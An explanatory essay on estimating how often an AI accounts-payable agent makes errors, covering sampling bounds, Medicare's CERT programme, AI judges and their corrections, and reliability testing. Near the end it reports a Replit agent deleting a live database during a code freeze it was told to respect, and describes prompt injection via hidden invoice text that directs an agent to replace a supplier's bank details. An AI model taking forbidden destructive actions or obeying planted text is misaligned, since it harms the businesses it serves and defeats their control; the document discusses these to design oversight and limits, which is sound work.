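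The blog post says that checking a fixed percentage means inspecting too much of small batches and too little of large ones, but its own figures imply the opposite. It suggests 50 checks for a batch of 500 and 125 for a batch of 3,200, so checking a fixed 10% would be right for the small batch and far too much for the large one.

Acceptance sampling is useful when a decision depends on the result, such as whether to release Friday's payments. But reporting only "passed" leaves out how many errors the checkers found. A week with no errors in 313 checks and a week with two errors both pass, although the upper bounds on their error rates are about 1% and 2%. A company that has to report how well its agent works should publish the number of checks, the number of errors and the bound.

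### How Medicare estimates its payment errors

The US government has used samples to estimate payment errors in traditional Medicare since 1996, according to *Medicare Program Integrity*, a brief from the health-policy organisation KFF. Medicare insures people aged 65 and over and younger people with long-term disabilities. In traditional Medicare, contractors pay claims from hospitals, doctors and equipment suppliers, and they rarely look at the medical records first. Only 30 of 24,974 sampled lines on claims from doctors and similar providers had received anything beyond automated review, according to the *2025 Medicare Fee-for-Service Supplemental Improper Payment Data* from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the programme.

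The agency measures errors through a programme called Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT), which CMS's *Medicare Program Integrity Manual* (2026) describes. A statistical contractor lists each claim once and leaves out later adjustments, so that it can't draw the same claim twice. It draws a stratified random sample from the list and reconciles the sampled claims with a separate file that the payment systems send daily. After a waiting period in which the payment contractor processes the claim as usual, reviewers ask the provider for the medical records and decide whether the payment followed Medicare's rules. Providers have 45 days to respond, according to CMS's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)*.

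For the 2025 fiscal year, CMS sampled 49,061 claims and reviewed 37,651 of them. Most of the others were hospital claims in categories that the calculation excludes. CMS estimated that improper payments amounted to 6.55% of the money paid, or $28.8 billion, with a two-sided 95% interval from 5.9% to 7.2%. Overpayments and underpayments both count as errors and do not cancel out.

For example, CMS took 18% of its sample from the stratum for medical equipment and supplies, which accounts for 2% of the payments. The estimated error rate there was 24.1%, but because CMS weights each stratum by the money it represents, equipment contributed only 8% of all improper payments. Even with 8,650 reviewed claims, the interval for the equipment error rate ran from 16.7% to 31.6%.

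The newest rate, for the 2026 fiscal year, is higher at 7.32%, or $33.96 billion, according to Hospice News' *Improper Fee-For-Service Medicare Payments Rise to $33B* (2026). It is based on claims from July 2024 to June 2025. The increase of 0.77 percentage points may not reflect a real change. If the 2026 interval is about as wide as the previous one, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in ten.

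In 2025, insufficient documentation accounted for 53% of the money CERT counted as improperly paid, and a complete lack of documentation for another 12%. CMS (2026) stresses that improper payments include those it had too little information to judge. Some of these payments were presumably correct, so 6.55% probably overstates the share of money Medicare should not have paid. The figure could also miss some wrong payments, because a fraudster can supply convincing records. The accounts-payable company would face the same ambiguity if it counted unverifiable changes as wrong, so it should report them separately, as CMS does.

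When a sample is too small, the interval around an estimated error rate can include impossible negative values. For example, CMS reviewed 76 claims from Wyoming and estimated an error rate of 18.5%, with an interval from −7.0% to 44.1%. This can happen when statisticians add and subtract the same margin from an estimate, which works well for large samples but not for small ones. The Clopper–Pearson method can't produce an impossible rate, but it applies to counts and not directly to money.

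CMS has also used much smaller samples to settle disputes over large sums. KFF's *Pauses in Federal Medicaid Funding for Minnesota* reports that the agency withheld $243.8 million from the state's Medicaid programme, which insures people with low incomes. It then reviewed 330 of the claims, found 78 of them deficient and refused to pay $112.8 million.

### Whether checking everything makes sampling obsolete

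Some vendors argue that companies no longer need samples because software can examine every transaction. MindBridge, which sells financial-monitoring software, makes this argument in *Why Sampling Breaks in Autonomous Finance*, saying that auditors adopted sampling because people couldn't check everything. It adds that an AI agent's errors tend to cluster, since one faulty instruction affects every transaction of a certain kind, so a sample might miss all the affected ones. MindBridge concedes that sampling "hasn't become mathematically obsolete", but expects continuous monitoring of all transactions to become the main form of oversight.

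The history is right. According to the AICPA, many auditors once examined every transaction, until American companies grew too large for this in the early twentieth century. The argument about clusters is weaker. A sample of 300 individual changes would almost certainly catch the wrong tax code on 2,000 invoices. It would probably miss a cluster of 50 errors, but it would be just as likely to miss 50 unrelated ones. Monitoring is faster, however, since software could flag the wrong tax code on Tuesday, while the sample would reveal it the following week.

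The main difficulty is that software finds only the errors it can recognise. It can compare every posted amount with the invoice total, or search all 50,000 changes for duplicate entries, and for these errors a full check is better than a sample. But a search for duplicates will not find a client dinner wrongly posted to the travel account. Recognising that error requires the same judgement as coding the receipt correctly. A company could use a second AI model to check every change, but it would then need to know how often that model is wrong.

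Medicare provides some evidence of this. According to ExecutiveGov's *Messick*, CMS runs more than 300 models around the clock to flag providers who bill in unusual ways. It still pays for CERT, and has awarded Serco a $109 million contract to support it. The models direct investigators to suspicious providers, while CERT uses a sample to estimate how much Medicare pays wrongly overall, including to providers whose billing looks normal.

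When CERT's reviewers checked medical records, they also found many errors in claims that software had already examined. Among the sampled lines from doctors and similar providers, 7.2% of those that had gone through automated review contained an error, compared with 20% of those that had received no review. The two groups may have covered different services, and the sample deliberately includes many risky ones, so the difference doesn't show how many errors the software prevented.

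A full check and a sample work best together. Suppose the agent makes 100 wrong changes in a week, and the company's monitoring software flags 70 of them, along with 250 correct changes. Staff can review all 320 flagged changes in about 53 hours and correct the 70 errors. But they can't tell from the software that 30 more errors remain. To estimate how many it missed, they have to check a random sample of the 49,680 changes it did not flag.

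If staff check 300 of the unflagged changes and find no errors, the bound is still about 1%, because a missing flag isn't evidence that a change is free of errors the software can't recognise. However, removing 70 of the errors raises the chance of a clean sample from 55% to 83%, so the company can aim for a lower bound with a larger sample and still have a reasonable chance of finding no errors. The company can also use the flags to stratify the changes. Staff check all of the flagged changes and a sample of the rest, and any errors in the sample show the company what kinds of mistakes its software misses.

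## Finding out whether a sampled change was right

The company's upper bound assumes that its staff judge all 300 sampled changes correctly. If they notice only half of the errors, finding none in the sample puts the upper bound at 2% instead of 1%. The company therefore needs a reference check, which is the most careful way available to determine whether a change was right, and it needs to know how often that check fails.

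The strongest evidence is a fact that emerges later, such as a supplier's confirmation of its bank account. A recalculation by fixed code is the next strongest, followed by a fresh entry by a person who has not seen the agent's answer. Review by a person who has seen the answer is the weakest, though it is quicker than redoing the work.

### Facts that emerge later

If the agent changes a supplier's bank details, an employee can check the change more reliably by asking the supplier which account it uses than by rereading the email that requested the change. The employee makes the call using the phone number in the contract rather than the one in the email.

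Few changes have such a clear test. A supplier's monthly statement shows whether the company posted all its invoices, but the supplier doesn't know which department ordered the goods. A supplier will probably complain if the company underpaid it but may not if the company paid it twice, so staff should ask about every sampled change of this kind instead of waiting for complaints. A fact the agent couldn't have known, such as a later credit note, doesn't count against it.

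### What fixed code can check

Fixed code can check every change, but only for errors it can detect, such as a miscalculated tax. Someone has to sort the company's rules into those code can check and those that need judgement, and companies may be tempted to use a language model for this.

In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) tested whether models can do it. He gave 832 conditions to four models from three developers, including GPT-4o and two Claude models. The conditions came from sources such as the EU AI Act, guidance for US securities brokers and the rules of a working credit agent. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases but split on 65% of the conditions from the AI Act.

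On the credit agent's own rules, the models tended to make the same mistake. All four classified 41 of the 73 conditions as checkable by code, but seven of those needed judgement. Their unanimous verdicts were therefore right 83% of the time, compared with 97% on regulatory text. One misleading rule forbade the agent to record a customer's consent unless the customer had given it. Code can look up the consent field, but the agent fills in that field itself, so the lookup doesn't show whether the customer consented.

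Rhodes first accepted a coded check if its results matched those of a reference judge, another language model. But matching showed only that the code reproduced the judge's answers, including its mistakes. He then accepted a check only if it read fields the agent couldn't write, responded when those fields changed, and gave the same result when the record was reworded. These criteria accepted 20 conditions, three of them wrongly, so they were hardly more accurate than unanimity and covered half as many rules.

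The 73 conditions came from a single agent, and the four models are old, although a newer one that Rhodes added called the agent's rules checkable even more often. Rhodes is concerned with firms that face thousands of outside rules, whereas an accounts-payable company with a few dozen can have an accountant sort them once. The point about fields still applies to that company. If the agent ticks a box marked "supplier called", the code should look for the call in the phone system's records.

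### How often reviewers miss errors

A person has to decide whether the remaining changes were right. The quickest way is to open the agent's entry next to the invoice and see whether it looks right, but people tend to rely too much on automated answers (automation bias).

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80% to 20%.

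In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had falsified some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the smallest errors and 55% of the largest.

Other research is less discouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task. Where experts did work that matched their real jobs, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. The company's checkers are experts doing their own job, so they may do better than 44%. But the radiologists saw a wrong suggestion in almost a third of cases, and a checker who sees one wrong entry in 200 has less reason to stay alert.

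Reviewers also miss errors if they don't open the source documents. An entry of $1,450, for example, will look fine to anyone who doesn't open the invoice for $1,540. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer, which checked drafts containing figures from company accounts. The reviewer caught none of the planted errors when it could not look anything up, 32% with one look-up, 48% with three and 100% with nine. Each setting had only 25 faulty drafts, and people may behave differently.

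The company can measure how many errors its checkers catch by planting some in the copies they work from, leaving the ledger untouched. If they find 32 of 40 planted errors, their catch rate is about 80%. If they then find no errors in a sample of 300 changes, the upper bound on the error rate is 1% ÷ 0.8, or 1.25%, which is 625 wrong changes a week. With a catch rate of 44%, the bound would be 2.3%. These figures are approximate, because 40 planted errors give only a rough catch rate and real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones.

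### Fresh entries and adjudication

A better method is to hide the agent's answer from the checker, as in the shadow trial. The checker codes the invoice from scratch. If the two entries differ, a senior accountant, the adjudicator, decides which is right without knowing which came from the agent. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), asking people to decide before they see an AI system's answer reduces over-reliance. Explanations from the system can increase it, so the checker shouldn't see the agent's note either.

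Medical researchers have long used this method for typing up paper forms. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, which examines four drug trials, calls entering the data twice far superior to checking a single entry by eye. In the West African malaria study, Shaffer and colleagues found that the two clerks disagreed on between 0.015% and 2.1% of values, depending on the site. They reported an error rate of 0% after a supervisor resolved the disagreements, but that figure leaves out any value that both clerks misread in the same way.

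An agent and a checker can make the same mistake. For the riskiest changes, the company can have two people code each invoice independently. If each person misses 20% of the agent's errors and their misses are unrelated, both will miss 4% of them. The real figure is likely to be higher because some errors are hard for anyone to catch.

A second checker can catch defects that the first one misses. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two people separately read 80 test conversations with an agent that takes café orders. One reported defects in 15 conversations and the other in nine, with eight conversations reported by both. They disagreed on another eight, and seven of those contained a real defect that one of them had missed.

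Adjudication also removes false alarms. In a larger batch, a second reviewer tried to refute each of 147 suspected defects, and only 85 were confirmed. The accounts-payable company needs this step because a checker who wrongly objects to 1% of correct changes will report about three false errors in every 300. If the true error rate is 0.5%, those false errors triple the estimate. Reviewing the few objections takes less than an hour, but it doesn't find the errors that the checker missed, which are among the nearly 300 changes marked as correct.

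### Why false flags outnumber real errors

Redoing 300 changes takes 50 hours, so the company might want an AI judge, a language model that decides whether each of the agent's changes was right. It can judge all 50,000. Suppose the true error rate is 0.5%, the judge catches 80% of the errors, and it wrongly flags 2% of the correct changes:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong changes | 200 | 50 | 250 |
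| Correct changes | 995 | 48,755 | 49,750 |
| Total | 1,195 | 48,805 | 50,000 |

The judge's flags give an error rate of 2.4%, nearly five times the true one, and 83% of those flags are false. A small false-flag rate matters, as it does with ClueBot NG's reverts, because correct cases far outnumber wrong ones, here by 199 to one.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges. The reported rate consists of the errors that the judge catches and the correct changes that it wrongly flags:

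reported rate = catch rate × true rate + false-flag rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

For the accounts-payable agent, this is (2.39% − 2%) ÷ (80% − 2%), or 0.5%, which is correct. But the company doesn't know the false-flag rate exactly. If it believes the rate is 1.5%, the formula gives 1.1%, or about 570 wrong changes a week. If it believes 2.5%, the result is slightly below zero, which the company would have to report as no errors.

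To measure a false-flag rate of 2% to within half a percentage point, the company needs reference checks on about 3,000 correct changes. With that many checks, it would hardly need the judge, because it could estimate the error rate directly. A random sample of 3,000 changes would contain about 15 errors, which would give a two-sided 95% interval for the error rate of 0.3% to 0.8%.

Researchers often calibrate judges on far fewer cases. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a model that decides whether two reviewers of a scientific paper made the same point. The model's false-flag rate of 3.2% comes from three mistakes in 94 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one calibration set had only three cases for estimating one of the judge's two error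 rates, and three of the four corrected results fell below zero.

The correction fails completely if the judge flags nothing. Zhang and colleagues' ordering agent had a quality gate that passed all 100 conversations in a batch where human review confirmed 23 defects. The judge did write notes about suspected bugs in 125 of a set of 220 conversations, but its scoring form had no category for most of them, and the gate didn't use its scores anyway. A company should therefore give its judge the error classes from its own definition sheet and test whether a planted error produces a flag that reaches a person.

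### Subtracting the judge's average mistake

Another approach does not require the company to know the judge's catch rate or false-flag rate. The judge assesses every change, and people carry out the reference check on a random subset. The company calculates how far the judge was off in that subset and subtracts the difference from the judge's overall figure:

estimate = share flagged among all changes − (share flagged in the subset − share truly wrong in the subset)

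Suppose the judge flags 2.39% of all 50,000 changes. In a random subset of 1,000, it flags 24, but the reference check finds that five of the 1,000 are wrong. The judge overstated the subset's error rate by 1.9 percentage points, and subtracting that from 2.39% gives an estimated error rate of 0.49% for all 50,000 changes.

Statisticians call this a difference estimator, and the method introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) is based on it. The estimate is right on average, even if the judge is poor, as long as the subset is random and the reference check is correct. In every application in that paper, treating the predictions as if they were true gave an interval that missed the real value. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), Chen, Lu and colleagues proved that the difference estimator is also more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large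 samples.

However, it can be less precise than ignoring the judge. Among the 1,000 changes in the subset, only about five are wrong, but the judge and the reference check disagree on about 21. The chance variation in the estimate comes from those 21 disagreements rather than the five errors. The company would need about 4,100 checks to match the precision of 1,000 ordinary ones.

A tuned version avoids this loss by giving the judge's figures less weight when they are less informative. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that tuning reduces the number of checks by a share of roughly R², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) derives the same rule for comparing translation systems. The next table applies the formulas to a judge with a catch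 rate of 80% and a false-flag rate of 2%, assuming a very large population.

| True error rate | Checks without a judge | Checks with the plain difference estimator | Checks with the tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000 | 350 | 330 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 610 | 480 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 2,200 | 780 |
| 0.5% | 1,000 | 4,100 | 870 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 20,000 | 970 |

An AI judge that cuts the work of checking changes by two thirds when an agent fails one time in five will save almost none of that work when the agent fails one time in a thousand. Research on AI judges mostly covers agents and models that fail often, so the savings it reports are a poor guide for accounts payable.

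When errors are rare, reducing false flags helps much more than catching more errors. At a true error rate of 0.5%, raising the catch rate from 80% to 100% would increase the saving from 13% to 20%. Cutting the false-flag rate from 2% to 0.05%, with the catch rate still at 80%, would increase the saving to 71%. A judge might get closer to that false-flag rate by flagging a change only when it can cite a document that contradicts the change.

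Even the tuned version doesn't help when the reference check finds no errors. The usual calculation then gives the judge no weight and produces an interval of zero width around 0%, as if the company had proved that the agent makes no mistakes. The company should use the rule of three instead. The standard intervals are also unreliable with one or two errors, because they assume a sample large enough for the estimate to follow a bell curve.

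### Why a judge's error rates don't carry over to another agent

A company that has measured a judge's error rates once may want to reuse them after updating or replacing the agent. This is risky because the new agent may produce changes that are easier or harder to judge. Suppose the updated agent still has an error rate of 0.5% but writes longer, more complicated entries, and the judge wrongly flags 3% of the correct ones instead of 2%. The old correction would then give an estimated error rate of 1.8%, and the company might withdraw a good update.

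*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) derives the size of this bias and cites an earlier analysis of three judges that assessed agents working on websites. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of the runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun that analysis, and it doesn't prove that length caused the drop.

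They then simulated four agents that differed in the kinds of runs they produced. They corrected each agent's success rate using the judge's average error rates, which they knew exactly. The corrected rates were off by up to 24.5 percentage points and never put the four agents in the right order in 250 repetitions. When they instead combined the judge's verdicts with human checks on a random sample of each agent's runs, the largest average error was below 0.3 points.

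These results are partly synthetic, and Ameur and colleagues had not yet run their protocol on real agents with live judges, so the bias in accounts payable could be much smaller. But the reason for the bias is general, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a similar problem with real models. Fiedler scored each judge by its catch rate minus its false-flag rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another. In one comparison, correcting both models' results with the same judge error rates made the better model look worse.

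The accounts-payable company can avoid the problem by drawing a new random subset for reference checks after every update. It already checks 300 changes a week, so it mainly needs to keep each version's results separate.

### When the judge shares the agent's mistakes

An agent and a judge built on the same model may misread an invoice in the same way. Suppose the judge catches 80% of errors that people planted but only 40% of the agent's own, because it repeats the agent's mistakes on the rest. If 0.5% of the agent's changes are wrong and the judge flags 2% of the correct ones, it flags 2.19% of all changes. The Rogan–Gladen correction, still using the 80% catch rate, then gives an estimated error rate of 0.24%, about half the true rate.

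The evidence is mixed on whether a judge shares blind spots with related models. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, a judge assessed product recommendations from four models, one of them from its own vendor, and understated the error-related rate by about four percentage points both for that model and for the other three. In Fiedler's biology test, a judge from Google's Gemma family scored only 0.18 when judging answers from a smaller Gemma model and 0.53 when judging those from an unrelated one. Mistral Large, a judge from neither family, had almost as large a gap, so the cause may be that the smaller Gemma model's answers were harder to judge rather than a shared blind spot.

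Using a judge from another developer is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee independent mistakes. The four models in Rhodes's study came from three developers and still made the same errors on the credit agent's rules. Ameur and colleagues also cite evidence that judges' mistakes coincide, and they show that taking a majority vote among repeated verdicts can increase the bias. If most verdicts on a certain kind of invoice are wrong, adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

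Letting such a judge overwrite the agent's work can do further harm. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, had two small open models review proposed solutions to 96 invented policy problems. When the proposal was correct, each model replaced it with a worse one in 85 of the 96 cases. When one of the models reviewed its own proposals, it corrected two and spoiled seven correct ones. The other corrected six and spoiled four. These problems were hard for such small models, so a stronger judge would probably do less damage to routine invoices. Even so, the accounts-payable company should let its judge flag changes for a person but not correct them.

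The difference estimator remains valid when the agent and the judge share mistakes, because the reference check on the random subset reveals errors that both missed. This works only if the checkers form their own view. In the study of product recommendations, people recorded their answers on a form that showed the judge's verdict, and the researchers acknowledge that this pulled the answers towards it. The company should therefore hide both the agent's entry and the judge's verdict from its checkers.

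## Limiting rare and severe errors

Even a perfect reference check finds errors only in the changes that staff check. Suppose the accounts-payable agent enters wrong bank details for a supplier once in every 100,000 changes, or about once every two weeks. Each of these errors has a 0.6% chance of falling in the weekly sample of 300, so staff would take 333 weeks on average, or more than six years, to find the first one. By then the agent would have made about 167 such errors, which would cost $6.7 million at $40,000 each.

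A long run of clean samples wouldn't rule out rare, severe errors. After a year with no errors in 15,600 checks, the upper bound on the error rate would still be 0.019%, or about ten wrong changes a week, which is roughly 20 times the true number. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean checks, or 19 years of sampling. The company can check more closely where it expects such errors, but it also has to limit how much damage each one can do.

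### Why testing alone can't establish a very low failure rate

Engineers met this problem long before AI agents existed. A common requirement for critical systems in airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated how much testing would justify confidence in such a figure. If an assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate and the software then runs for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is:

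t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is 50%. An assessor who wants a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore has to test for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. The formula also works for changes. After 3,000 checks that find no errors, the chance that all of the next week's 50,000 changes will be right is 3,000 ÷ 53,000, or 5.7%.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers who ran 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and one failure is far too few for a reliable estimate.

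A company could test an accounts-payable agent much faster than an aircraft, for example by running it on a million old invoices overnight. But as Butler and Finelli point out, testers also have to determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than running the program. At ten minutes each, a million checks would take about 167,000 hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledged that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but said that doubts about the test set-up and the answer key then become more important.

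The company could also correct the agent whenever it finds an error. The returns diminish because the most frequent errors appear first, so later corrections remove rarer ones. In the 1993 paper's data from a command and control system, the estimated time between failures rose 3.7-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. A correction can also introduce a new fault, which testing can rule out only through another long run without failures.

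The lowest failure rate that testing can show depends on how much testing someone can do. For a company that checks 300 changes a week, it is well above one in 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini deny having proposed a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, although people often cite their 1993 paper for one.

### Adding evidence from before the test

An assessor who already has good reason to trust a system needs to test it less. With conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor can use such reasons without overstating them. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the error rate is at most 0.001%", and the calculation uses the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with those beliefs.

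Suppose the accounts-payable company wants 95% confidence that the rate of serious errors is at most 0.1%. Let θ be its confidence before testing that the rate is at most 0.001%. In the worst case, the remaining probability, 1 − θ, belongs to an agent whose error rate is just above 0.1%, because of all the unacceptable agents this one is the most likely to produce a clean sample. After n clean checks, the company's confidence is:

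θ × 0.99999^n ÷ (θ × 0.99999^n + (1 − θ) × 0.999^n)

| Confidence before testing | Clean checks needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 755 |
| 50% | 2,973 |
| 10% | 5,191 |

The standard calculation requires 2,995 clean checks, so this method helps only a company that starts out fairly confident. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) found the same pattern for self-driving cars. The standard method requires a car to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it is as safe as a human driver. Starting with 90% confidence that the car is 100 times safer reduces the requirement to 69 million miles, while starting with 10% confidence raises it to 476 million.

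The saving disappears if a failure occurs. In one of the study's examples, a single fatality raises the confident assessor's requirement to 3.9 billion miles, more than three times the requirement for an assessor who started by treating all rates as equally likely. No amount of driving without a fatality can support a claim of a lower rate than the one the assessor believed in at the start.

An accounts-payable agent has little of the evidence that could justify 90%. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) mentions long successful use elsewhere, components that experts have analysed in detail, and the quality of the development process. Other customers' experience with the agent involves different suppliers and accounting manuals. Experts can analyse the ordinary code around a language model, but they can't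 predict the model's mistakes by inspecting the model itself.

A vendor's record with earlier agents adds less assurance than it seems to. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an assessor who started with no opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After eight successful agents, that chance is 90%. But knowing that each of the eight had an error rate below 0.001% would require about 300,000 checks without an error on each agent.

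Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) also warn, in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, that results from one configuration may no longer hold after a change to the model, prompt or tools. The study of self-driving cars includes a way to carry evidence over to a new version if the assessor can justify high confidence that the new version is no worse. Such confidence is hard to justify for a language model, because an update can improve its average performance while making it worse on a particular kind of invoice.

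The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. This is a realistic concern because the agent's errors can come in groups.

Strong prior confidence is easier to justify for simple safeguards. The self-driving study suggests that an assessor might reach 90% prior confidence because simple, verifiable safety systems back up the car's machine learning. A company can likewise read and test a few lines of code that block any payment above $2,000.

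### Checking risky changes more often

The company can find some rare errors sooner by basing each change's chance of selection on how risky the change looks. Software might assign a high chance to new bank details and a low one to a taxi fare. It then draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each change and selects the change if the number is below the assigned chance.

As with separate strata, the company has to weight the errors it finds. Each one counts as 1 divided by its chance of selection. Suppose a week contains exactly three wrong changes:

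| Wrong change | Chance of selection | Weight if found | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| New bank details | 50% | 2 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 |
| Large invoice from a new supplier | 10% | 10 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 |
| Taxi fare in the wrong department | 1% | 100 | 0.01 × 100 = 1 |

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals three, the correct number. But it can be far off in a single week. The sample misses all three errors 45% of the time, giving an estimate of zero, and if it includes the taxi fare, the estimate is at least 100. The company should therefore average the results over many weeks.

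The reweighting works only if the company gives every change some chance of being sampled and records those chances before drawing the sample. If it never samples taxi fares, no weight can account for the errors among them.

Suppose the software classifies 500 of the week's changes as risky and selects 40% of them for checking, along with 0.2% of the other 49,500. This takes about 300 checks a week, as before. If all the wrong bank details are among the risky changes, staff will find the first one after about five weeks on average, instead of more than six years. If they are all among the other changes, the average will be 19 years.

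As with the separate sample of bank edits, this focus weakens the overall bound. If the sample contains no errors, the company can exclude six or more wrong changes among the 500 risky ones at 95% confidence. But the errors could all be among the changes with a 0.2% chance of selection, so the upper bound for the whole week is about 1,500 wrong changes. A simple random sample of the same size, also with no errors, would give an upper bound of 500.

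Testing can also concentrate on risky conditions. Pan and colleagues recommend this because random tests may rarely encounter the conditions that cause the most serious failures. For example, an invoice might show two bank accounts, one of them belonging to a debt collector. If one change in 2,000 involves such an invoice, and the agent picks the wrong account 2% of the time, the resulting error rate is:

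1/2,000 × 2% = 1 in 100,000

A few hundred test invoices with two accounts are enough to roughly estimate the 2% figure, and software can count how often such invoices arrive. The calculation covers only conditions someone has thought of, so it does not bound the total error rate.

### Forecasting rare errors from test results

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test. A model may fail only occasionally on the same request, so the method measures the probability of failure for each test request instead of marking a single answer right or wrong. It then tracks how the highest probabilities grow as the number of requests increases.

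Let Q(n) be the failure probability that only the worst 1 in n requests reach. The researchers found that each time n increases tenfold, −ln Q(n) tends to fall by about the same proportion. They fit this relationship to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extended it to larger values of n.

Suppose the company measures the agent's error probability on each of 1,000 invoices. The worst 1 in 100 have an error probability of at least 0.1%, and the worst 1 in 1,000 have at least 1%. Between these two points, −ln Q falls from 6.91 to 4.61, or by a third. Reducing it by a third twice more gives the forecasts:

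| Worst invoices | −ln Q | Error probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% (forecast) |

The company should therefore expect an occasional invoice that the agent has about a one-in-eight chance of getting wrong, even though the chance was much lower for every test invoice.

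Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude 3 and 3.5 models, mainly by forecasting whether requests for dangerous chemical or biological information would succeed. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability of success among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The share was 72% across all test sizes, which started at 100 requests. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all probabilities rather than the highest ten.

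For an accounts department, a forecast that is off by a factor of ten could mean one wrong payment every three days instead of one a month. The method also gives no confidence bound, and because it relies on only ten results, a different set of test requests can change the forecast. The researchers mostly calculated the chance of one specific answer from the model's internal probabilities, but measuring small probabilities for an agent that takes many steps would require running it thousands of times on each invoice.

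The researchers made forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many requests as they tested, and always for requests of the same kind. A forecast based on last year's invoices doesn't cover invoices from a new supplier with an unfamiliar layout. The company could use the method to find which kinds of invoice need tighter limits, but not to claim that severe errors stay below a particular rate.

### Why hostile inputs have no stable error rate

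Some people will try to make the agent fail. For example, a fraudster can hide text in an invoice that tells the agent to replace the supplier's bank details, an attack known as prompt injection. A language model receives both its instructions and the invoice as text, so it may follow the hidden text as if it were part of its instructions.

The error rate then depends on what the fraudster does. Suppose the agent obeys such text in one in five malicious invoices, but none arrived last quarter. Its measured error rate from these attacks is zero. If 50 malicious invoices arrive next week, it will obey about ten of them, even though the agent hasn't changed.

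Fraudsters also learn from their attempts. If an attack works 1% of the time, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success, by the same calculation that gives the company's upper bound. Once a fraudster finds wording that works, they will use it again, so the 1% rate no longer applies. Jones and colleagues therefore limit their forecasts to attackers who do not adapt.

The company should still test known attacks and report how many succeed, although the result does not predict what share of future attacks will work. Pan and colleagues recommend distinguishing information an agent has verified from information it has only encountered, and treating neither as permission to act. Software outside the agent has to decide which actions are allowed, using rules the agent can't change, so that it can still block a forbidden action if the text of an invoice persuades the agent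 to attempt one.

### Instructions and technical limits

In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted a live database while helping Jason Lemkin, a software investor, build an application. Lemkin reported on X that the deletion happened during a code freeze, when he had told the agent not to make changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied that the deletion should never have been possible and that the company had begun to separate customers' development databases from their live ones automatically.

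Lemkin's instruction worked only if the agent obeyed it. If the agent's account had been limited to a development copy of the database, the same command would have destroyed test data and left the live records intact, whatever the reason for the agent's mistake. This limit wouldn't have made the agent more obedient, and it wouldn't protect a live database that an agent needs to edit for its job.

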